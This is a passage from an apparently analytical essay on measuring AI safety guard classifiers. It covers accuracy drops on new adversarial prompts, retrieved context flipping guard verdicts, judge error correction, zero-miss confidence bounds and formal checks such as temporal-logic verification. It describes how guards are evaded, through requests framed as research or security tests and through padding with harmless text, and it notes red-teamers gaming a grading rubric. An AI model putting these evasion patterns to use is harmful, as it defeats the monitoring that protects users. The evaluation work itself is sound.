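Public test sets can greatly overstate a guard model's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% on the 145 written for the study.

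Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. The paper's figures imply the recall values below, which are ranges because Young doesn't give separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
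|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
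| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard 7B, had an overall accuracy of 38.0% and is missing from Young's comparison of public and new prompts.

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but almost all of that drop comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching nine in ten of the public ones but only about a third of the new ones.

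Recall on new attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate is a better basis for choosing a guard than the size of its drop in accuracy. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. That advice is doubtful because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either group and blocked about a third of all harmless ones, which isn't far from flagging at random.

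The drops may be due to contamination, meaning that the guards' training data included test items or close copies of them. The guards with the best public results had some of the largest drops, as we would expect if contamination were the cause. But the new prompts may also be harder. The public benchmark JailbreakBench contains direct requests for things like malware, while many of the new prompts present a request as research or a company security test. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

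Error rates on public prompts are evidence that difficulty matters. Across the guards, they were between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench categories but about 55% on two collections of jailbreak prompts. All of these prompts were public, so publication alone can't explain the difference.

An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations by writing new items that match the public ones in harm category, attack family and directness. If recall were still much lower on the new items, contamination would be the more likely cause. In either case, a developer needs a private test set and should replace items once they become public or are used to train a classifier.

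### Retrieved documents and other context

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to a request before the model answers. A guard that reads the whole request must then classify a harmful question surrounded by harmless text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, both alone and with five harmless Wikipedia passages.

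Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on requests, from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. Of these changes, 72% were for the worse, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the most affected, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were for the worse, which implies that it missed roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful requests.

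When the guards checked models' answers instead, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model used here as a guard, was the second most stable at checking requests but the least stable at checking answers.

Adding a single passage changed many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Random passages changed verdicts too. On 1,569 harmless requests that look harmful, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but only a third of those changes were for the worse, so the false-positive rate fell. Harmless text seems to make guards more likely to answer "safe". An evaluator who added passages only to harmless requests would conclude that the passages make guards better.

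She et al. define the flip rate as the share of verdicts that change when the context changes. Measuring it requires no labels, because the evaluator just runs each item twice and compares the verdicts. This makes it easy to test many kinds of context. But the flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a guard that lets everything through has a flip rate of zero.

The guard's own instructions are also part of the context. Young tried seven prompt templates and found that ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. An evaluator should therefore test a guard with the exact instructions the service will use.

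### Disagreement over labels

Some of Young's new prompts have debatable labels. The scoring treats a "boundary" category as harmful, and that category includes questions about which household chemicals people should never mix and how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprenticeship. Another prompt is a request for a chatbot to ignore a shop's returns policy and explain how to get a refund. A shop might want to block that, but there is no reason for a guard designed to stop weapons and abuse to do so. Such labels could explain part of the drop on new prompts, alongside contamination and difficulty.

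Young reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 between the people who labelled the new prompts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement, so the labellers applied the same standard. The guards' developers may have had a different one in mind.

Two labels per item would help, one under the classifier's published policy and one under the policy of the service that might use it. If the classifier misses an item that is harmful under both policies, it has made an error. If the item is harmful only under the service's policy, the miss means the classifier is unsuitable for that service. At least two people should label each item independently, and results should be reported with and without the items they can't agree on. Wrong labels matter most when error rates are low. If 20 of 1,000 items labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 2%.

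### What counts as a miss

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 attack prompts to a model guarded by a classifier, and the classifier lets 200 through. The model refuses 120 of those, gives harmless or useless answers to 50, and gives harmful answers to 30. The miss rate is 20% if a miss is a harmful prompt that gets past the classifier, and 3% if it is a harmful answer that reaches the user.

The 20% figure is better for comparing classifiers, or for predicting what would happen if the same classifier guarded a model that refuses less. The 3% figure is better for estimating what an attacker could get from this system. To calculate both, an evaluator has to record the classifier's verdict and the text the user received.

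The second figure depends heavily on whether the attacks work. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their red-teamers' prompts on a model without safety training, and only about 16% produced answers that counted as harmful. They think this is because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%, which is a much smaller reduction from 16% than it would be from 100%. For their automated test, the researchers removed prompts that did not draw a harmful answer from the unrestricted model, which is good practice for any such test.

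Some classifier responses are neither a pass nor a block. Young gives two miss rates for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, 12.5% in one passage and about 50% in the main results. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure leaves out responses that the software couldn't read as a verdict. In 11.1% of cases, this guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. If a safety layer lets items through when it has no clear verdict, every harmful item among them becomes a miss, so an evaluator should count these items according to what the deployed software does.

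### Grading answers with a rubric

An answer can be incomplete, wrong or in code, so deciding whether it is harmful takes more than a quick look. The method used for Constitutional Classifiers compares each answer with what an unrestricted model would have written:

1. The researchers put the harmful question, without any jailbreak, to a model that has had no training to refuse, and collect five answers.
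2. A language model lists the key facts in each answer by topic and merges the lists into a rubric, keeping what most of the answers share.
3. If the answer under test is in code or another language, a model first rewrites it in plain English.
4. A grading model counts how many of the rubric's topics the answer covers.
5. Another model checks whether the answer really addresses the original question.

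The number of topics an answer must cover to count as harmful depends on α, the average number that the unrestricted answers cover. The automated test required a quarter of α, rounded up, with a minimum of two topics, or max(2, ⌈α/4⌉). The red-teaming programme required half of α, rounded up, or ⌈α/2⌉, and left out the fifth step. If α is 10, an answer needs three topics in the automated test and five in the red-teaming programme.

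The choice of pass mark can change the conclusion. When an answer needed half the detail of an unrestricted answer to pass, nine red-teaming reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten target questions, but no report contained more than five when the pass mark was full detail.

People can also exploit a rubric. The red-teamers earned money according to how many answers passed, and some found ways to pass without getting much dangerous help. They asked for very long answers, which covered more topics, or reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. The red-teaming results therefore probably overstate how much useful information attackers obtained. A rubric can also understate the danger of an answer that covers only one topic, if that topic is the one an attacker needs.

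### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful, has error rates of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it calls harmful, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that it calls harmless. The judge's count includes the harmful answers it recognises and the harmless ones it gets wrong:

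observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect.

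A judge has the same base-rate problem as a classifier on live traffic. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 labels the answers to 3% of attack prompts as harmful, the corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge would label 300 as harmful, but about 198 of those would be harmless. It would also miss about 11 of the roughly 113 harmful answers.

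The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set that people have labelled by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate among n test answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the calibration set.

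If the evaluator in the example tested 10,000 answers and calibrated the judge on 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 3%, which is too wide to establish much. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which rests on four errors in 200 harmless answers. With 5,000 harmless calibration answers, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.6% to 1.7%. When harmful answers are rare, evaluators should therefore put most of their labelling effort into harmless ones. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

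The formula can also give a negative result. With this judge, an observed rate of 1.5% would give about −0.6%, which Lee and colleagues' method would report as zero. That zero would mean only that the judge's errors could account for everything it flagged.

Researchers disagree somewhat about reusing a calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of positive answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that they often change depending on which model is being judged. He used models to mark answers to exam questions and measured J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when marking one model's answers and 0.38 when marking another's. For one of the two subjects he examined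 closely, reusing one model's calibration led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. If J is 0.2, a one-percentage-point error in specificity can shift the corrected rate by almost five points. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with a shared calibration could make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

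His experiments concern correct and incorrect answers, but the problem may well be worse for safety layers. A good classifier blocks the most obviously harmful answers, and those that get past it are likely to be harder for the judge to classify too. A judge calibrated on an unguarded model's answers could therefore have much lower sensitivity on a guarded model's answers. An evaluator comparing two safety layers should label a sample of answers from each.

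## What does a test with zero false negatives show?

A safety classifier that misses nothing in a test can still miss harmful items in use. A clean result only puts an upper limit on the miss rate, and the limit depends mainly on how many independent items the evaluator tested. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds. None of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest, so the risk is evidently low, but not necessarily zero.

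### The upper bound

Suppose a classifier's true miss rate is p and its misses are independent. It catches each harmful item with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n harmful items in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. A classifier that misses 1% of harmful items therefore has a 37% chance of catching all 100 in a test of 100.

To get a 95% upper confidence bound, the evaluator finds the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

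p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a classifier has zero false negatives on n harmful inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false negative rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

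| Items tested, with no misses | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many items. The 95% confidence level means that if evaluators used this method in many tests, the true miss rate would be above the bound in at most 5% of them. This bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows for error in both directions, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/n.

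One miss in 520 items raises the upper bound on the false negative rate only from 0.57% to about 0.91%, so a developer who reports a single miss may have better evidence than a developer who reports none on a smaller test.

Requiring a perfect score can also fail good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half of what a 0.1% limit allows, has only a 22% chance of catching all 2,995 items. If the test allows one miss, it needs about 4,740 items to support the same limit, and the classifier's chance of passing rises to 31%. The evaluator has to choose how many misses to allow before seeing the results.

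### Related items

Test items are rarely independent. An evaluator may write ten prompts from one template, and a classifier that catches one of them will usually catch the rest. The standard correction comes from survey sampling:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two items from the same template, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 520 prompts from 52 templates (m = 10) and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The prompts then give only as much information as about 95 independent items, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 3.1%.

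*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, because the correction is only an approximation based on variance. One alternative it recommends is a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own miss rate. With the same 52 templates and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 2.0%.

The two figures differ because a correlation of 0.5 doesn't fully determine how misses cluster. Under the least favourable pattern with that correlation, the bound is about 3.2%. The quick calculation is therefore close to the worst case, and 3.1% is a reasonable figure for a cautious evaluator.

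A perfect score makes the correlation hard to estimate, because a test with no misses can't show whether misses would cluster by template. An evaluator could estimate the correlation using results from an earlier version of the classifier that missed some items. Otherwise, the safest choice is to assume a correlation of 1, which means counting templates instead of prompts. With 52 templates, the upper bound on the false negative rate is then 5.6%.

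Results on related test questions can be very highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between results on the same rule was 0.90, so roughly 5,000 questions provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. A perfect score on 130 independent questions gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate, compared with 0.06% for 5,000. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds related prompts in widely used benchmarks. The 5,681 jailbreak attempts against Constitutional Classifiers may also amount to fewer independent tests, because they shared ten questions.

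Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of responses that were harmful is more relevant to users, but readers can't calculate it from the card because Anthropic counted prompts, not responses.

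Correlation between related items also matters when a developer sets a threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines a threshold that another team had set using 1,000 sentences. Drawing whole documents instead of separate sentences would divide the effective sample size by 3.1 for a threshold at the 80% level, but by only 1.6 at the 95% level. The correlation therefore depends on the threshold, and an evaluator should estimate it at the one the service will use.

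### Several categories at once

Suppose a test has ten harm categories with 50 independent items in each, and the classifier misses nothing. The upper bound on the false negative rate is 0.6% for all 500 items together, but that applies only to the average over an equal mix of the categories. For one category chosen in advance, the bound is 5.8%.

A claim about all ten categories together needs a higher bound than a claim about one. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that separate 95% bounds don't give a 95% guarantee that all of them hold. If the true miss rate were just above 5.8% in every category, each category would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The chance of at least one perfect score among the ten would be about 40%, and the 5.8% bound for that category would be wrong.

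The simplest solution is to divide the 5% risk of error by the number of categories. With ten categories of 50 items, the joint bound is 1 − 0.005^(1/50), so the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the classifier misses no more than about 10% of the items in any category. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation ln(M/α)/n for M categories of n items each and an accepted risk of error α. It also shows that no method that works in every case can do much better.

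Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting only for the categories with perfect scores, because chance partly determines which categories those are. Suppose the true miss rate is 6% in all ten categories. There is a 30% chance that exactly one category gets a perfect score. An evaluator who then corrected for only one category would report a bound of 5.8%, which is below the true rate. The method would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time instead of 5%.

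To show that a classifier's miss rate is at most 1% in every one of ten categories, an evaluator needs 528 independent items per category, or 5,280 in total, and the classifier must catch all of them. Showing this for a single category would take 299 items. Most of the increase comes from testing each category separately, and making the claim for all ten jointly less than doubles the number of items.

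### Harms that the judge misses

If a miss means that a harmful answer reached the user, it is counted only when a judge recognises the answer as harmful. A judge with 80% sensitivity records only four-fifths of true misses on average, so the evaluator has to divide the upper bound on the miss rate by 0.8. With no recorded misses on 300 independent items, this correction raises the bound from about 1.0% to 1.24%. The judge's false alarms don't matter because they could only have added to the count, which was zero.

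The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known harmful answers, its true sensitivity could be as low as 66%. Splitting the 5% risk of error equally between the two estimates gives an upper bound of about 1.8%.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of an item by one language model are worth about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123. It would help much more to have people check a random sample of the answers the judge called harmless.

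### Which items the bound covers

The bound applies to items drawn in the same way as the test items. If an evaluator tests a random sample from a collection of attack prompts, the bound applies to the miss rate on that collection. It doesn't limit the miss rate on other prompts unless there is some reason to think they are similar to those in the collection.

Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the collections don't represent ordinary traffic, but they were never meant to. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

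The guarded model's settings also matter, including temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a model's answers to one fixed prompt. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The result at 0.7 was correct for that setting, but a developer who raised the temperature could no longer rely on it.

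Even with fixed settings, one run per prompt can be misleading. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result over 20 runs. A single run disagreed with that result on about 7.5% of prompts, and using the majority of three runs reduced this to 5%. These figures are for a model's own refusals. A classifier that reads only the request will normally give the same score each time, but the result for a whole safety layer can vary because the model's answer changes between runs.

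A test on a sample can't support a claim about every possible input, however large the sample is. That kind of claim needs a coded rule or a mathematical proof.

### Zero-failure testing

A developer can always get zero false negatives on a test by lowering the threshold far enough. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) set the threshold so that the classifier catches every positive item in the test, then report how well it classifies the negatives. In the earlier example with five harmful and five harmless items, this method would give a 40% false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.25.

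They studied software that estimates a customer's age at self-checkout. Selling to someone under age breaks the law, while wrongly flagging an adult only means a shop assistant has to check. They tested two older neural networks, CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN, on photographs of people aged 12 to 17, and raised the age threshold until no under-age person passed. They then counted how many adults aged 18 to 49 the system would flag at that threshold. Each figure below is the average of three trained versions of the network.

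| Under-age photos in the test | Adults flagged, CORAL-CNN | Adults flagged, OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57% | 44% |
| 200 | 62% | 59% |
| 600 | 66% | 70% |
| 1,550 | 69% | 87% |

OR-CNN looks better than the other network on 60 photos but much worse on 1,550. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that it makes more very large errors, which a small test is likely to miss. Many shops would accept flagging anyone who looks under 25, but with the largest test, the networks still flagged 47% and 77% of people aged 25 to 49.

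Each smaller set of photos is part of the larger ones, so adding photos can only make the test harder. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest building tests in stages, such as a core set of ordinary photos and a stricter set that adds people wearing sunglasses or make-up. For a safety classifier, an evaluator could start with direct requests and add one attack family at a time. At each stage, the evaluator could measure how much the false-positive rate rises when the classifier must also catch the new family.

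Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the test items can make a classifier look more reliable than it would with a threshold set in advance. The classifier can't fail such a test, so the zero itself isn't evidence. In their own results, for all six trained networks, the threshold that missed nobody among the 60 photos would have let through at least one under-age person among the 1,550.

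If the items are independent, a developer who sets the threshold at the hardest of n positive items should expect to miss about 1 in n + 1 new ones, or 1.6% with 60 items. The 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) still holds in this simple case, because the true miss rate exceeds a value u only if all n items fell outside the hardest fraction u of all positive items, which has a probability of (1 − u)^n.

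The bound does not hold if the developer also uses the test items to choose between models, rewrite a classifier's instructions or fix individual misses. A developer who keeps patching a classifier and rerunning the same test will eventually reach zero false negatives, but that result will provide almost no evidence of how the classifier performs on new items. Running the finished classifier once on items withheld from development avoids this problem.

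A single wrong label can also ruin a zero-failure test. In another set of photos, people guessed the ages of 215 people recorded as children. To catch all of them, a shop would have had to check everyone who looked under 43, because one was a man who looked about 43 but whose recorded age was 6. Without him, the threshold would have been 29.

Some evaluators allow a few misses so that one odd item can't dominate the result. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to correct the test set, because allowing misses makes it unclear whether a miss is due to a bad test item or the classifier. That is a good reason to check labels carefully, but evaluators should do so before the test. If they remove awkward items only after seeing which ones the classifier missed, they can reach zero false negatives with almost any classifier.

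### When a clean result is strong evidence

In a preprint, Kaur asks how much a perfect score should change an evaluator's mind. TheVALUE measured is the rate at which test prompts draw harmful output from a model, which is equivalent to a safety layer's miss rate. The preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but anyone can check its main results because they follow from short formulas.

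The formula (1 − p)^n also gives what Kaur calls the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a system with miss rate p gets a perfect score:

| True miss rate | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
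| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Test sets of this size are very likely to reveal a miss rate of 1%, but they will usually show no misses if the rate is 0.01%.

Kaur uses the first row to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator considers miss rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The chance of a perfect score on 520 independent items is 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one, so a perfect score moves the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, and the odds move only to 1.3 to 1.

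This argument is convincing when failures are common. Many of the guard models described earlier missed between 10% and 50% of harmful items. A guard with a 10.9% miss rate, like WildGuard's in *Safety-Flag*, would have only a 0.3% chance of a perfect score on 50 independent items, so zero misses on even a small, varied test would be good evidence that a new guard has a lower miss rate than that.

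Even a low miss rate matters, because attackers can try many times. If a safety layer misses 0.1% of attacks and someone makes 1,000 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

A perfect score on 138 items doubles the odds that the miss rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. Doubling the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% takes 1,386 items, and doubling the odds of 0.005% over 0.01% takes 13,862. Kaur assumes that nobody could realistically test more than 100,000 independent items. On that assumption, a perfect score can't double the odds that the miss rate is half of a feared value if that value is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for rates that low, and doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is that rare.

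The cut-off depends on how much the evaluator requires the odds to change. If they must change tenfold, it moves to about 1 in 22,000. Kaur suggests basing the requirement on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds, the odds need to change by a factor of 100. The test then needs 915 items if the feared rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

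Comparing two systems takes more data than setting an upper limit on one system's miss rate. An evaluator needs about 3,700 independent items per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 0.5% and 1%. Two perfect scores on 520 items therefore can't show which classifier is better.

Kaur claims in the abstract that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure above a certain miss rate, which is about 0.13% for 520 items. This can mislead, because above about 0.27% a single failure also favours the lower of the two miss rates being compared. At a miss rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five misses in 520 items, so a single miss is reassuring. A clean result is more reassuring still, but it doesn't outweigh evidence of danger, because the single miss isn't evidence of danger in that comparison.

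If a developer claims that a classifier never misses a certain kind of request, one reproduced miss disproves the claim, but no number of tests without a miss can prove it.

Kaur's method also requires the evaluator to say how likely each miss rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends this approach. It warns that using a cautious 95% upper bound in later calculations can give misleading results, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to different estimates. With no misses in 520 items, two common neutral assumptions give expected miss rates of 0.19% and 0.10%, both far below the upper bound of 0.57%. A team that treated 0.57% as the likely rate would badly overestimate how many harmful answers a service will produce in a year. The upper bound is still better for deciding whether a classifier meets a stated limit, since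 it doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion.

When harmful answers are so rare that finding none in a benchmark is uninformative, an evaluator can change the sampling method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers in 500. Each estimate covers a single request, so it measures how often the model will give a harmful answer to a known attack, but not how many other attacks would work.

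## When can a safety layer guarantee that it misses nothing?

A safety layer can guarantee that it blocks every action that breaks a precise rule, as long as software checks every action and the data it checks is correct. It can't give the same guarantee for harm in general, because no precise rule covers everything that people would call harmful. Developers use "zero false negatives" for four different claims:

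| Claim | What it means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No misses observed | The classifier caught every harmful item in one test | The labels are right |
| Bounded miss rate | The true miss rate is below a stated limit, with stated confidence | New items resemble the tested ones |
| Proved property | Every behaviour of a mathematical model obeys a written rule | The model matches the real system, and the rule captures the harm |
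| Enforced rule | Software blocks every action whose recorded data breaks a rule | Every action passes through the check, and the data is correct |

More testing can lower the upper bound on a safety layer's miss rate but never bring it to zero. A proof or an enforced rule can guarantee zero misses, but only for violations of the rule as written.

### A dose limit in code

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders, and one drug has a limit of 1,000 mg per dose. Before an order reaches the pharmacy, software blocks it if the number in the dose field exceeds the limit.

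The check is a single comparison, so a programmer can show that it works for every possible number. How the rule is written still matters, because in most programming languages a corrupted value stored as "not a number" doesn't count as greater than 1,000. A rule that blocks doses above 1,000 would let that value through, while a rule that allows only doses between 0 and 1,000 would block it. The guarantee also requires that every order pass through the check, including those from bulk imports and emergency screens, and that the software block an order if the check doesn't finish.

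If the hospital gets all of this right, no recorded value above 1,000 gets through, but patients can still receive an overdose. An order for 2 grams passes if the software compares the number 2 with the limit and ignores the unit. Three orders of 600 mg for the same hour pass because each is below the limit. If the system tells a patient in a chat message to take six tablets at once, there is no order to check.

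The hospital can fix some of these problems by extending the rule. The software could convert every dose to milligrams and add up all the doses from the past 24 hours. But the total is right only if the software has a record of every dose, including those from other hospitals. The hospital needs a classifier to check the chat message, because no field contains the dose.

Suppose reviewers find 100 harmful drafts in the hospital's records. Of these, 70 have a recorded number above the limit, 12 have a unit problem, 10 split the dose, and 8 give dangerous advice in free text. The original check catches the first 70 and none of the other 30. Its miss rate is 0% if "harmful" means breaking the written rule, and 30% if it means endangering the patient.

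A learned component can also introduce errors before the check runs. Lonkar describes such errors in software that reads financial documents, including misplaced decimal points, lost minus signs and amounts given in thousands. If a model reads a scanned dose of 5,000 mg as 500 mg, the order passes the check. Lonkar recommends storing the original text separately from the converted value, which lets a reviewer see where an error arose.

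Strict limits can also block legitimate treatment. Some patients may need more than the usual maximum, so a hospital would probably let doctors override the check. The guarantee then excludes overridden orders, so an evaluator should count them.

### Checking plans with temporal logic

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, an infusion pump must not start until a nurse has confirmed the dose. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The pump rule becomes ¬start U confirmed, which means "start" stays false until "confirmed" becomes true.

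Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, use LTL to check driving instructions. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, works in a loop:

1. A language model translates an instruction, such as a route, into an LTL formula.
2. A second model replaces the formula's basic terms with the closest matches from the safety rules, so that both use the same vocabulary.
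3. Software converts the formula and the rules into Büchi automata, which are networks of states that represent every sequence of events a formula allows.
4. A checker tests whether the rules allow every sequence that the task formula allows.
5. If they don't, the checker returns a counterexample, and the language models use it to rewrite the formula.

If a formula passes, it provably allows nothing that the written rules forbid. This proof is much stronger evidence than a test because it covers infinitely many sequences of events.

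Li and colleagues trained a small model for the task, and 98% of its first drafts broke the safety rules, as did 100% of those from the other models they tried. After the check-and-repair loop, the violation rate was 0% for every model, including those with no special training, because the system is designed never to output a formula that fails the check. The loop has a timeout and a maximum number of repairs, so some tasks could end with no formula. An evaluator should report how often that happens alongside the 0%.

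The proof depends on the language model matching each manoeuvre to the right term. If the model picks the wrong term, the checker will verify the wrong statement, even though the checker itself works correctly. A formula can also require less than its author intended. In the paper's worked example, the system adds a clause meant to make a car begin by driving straight for 200 metres. Every possible route satisfies the clause as written, because it only requires that a car at the start either eventually drives straight for 200 metres or never does.

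Repairs can also change what the user asked for. On 1,000 navigation tasks, the score for preserving the user's intent fell from 94.7% after the first stage of training to 91.1% after the last. Li and colleagues accept this because they put safety rules ahead of faithful translation. Even if the formula is perfect, the car still has to follow it and detect its surroundings correctly.

### "Almost surely safe" generation

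In probability theory, something happens almost surely if its probability is 1. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text generation. Its system, InferenceGuard, steers a language model's choice of words without changing the model's weights.

A separate cost model scores the text for harm as the language model writes it, and each answer has a harm budget. The system tracks the remaining budget z, which changes with each token:

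z_new = (z − cost of the token) / γ.

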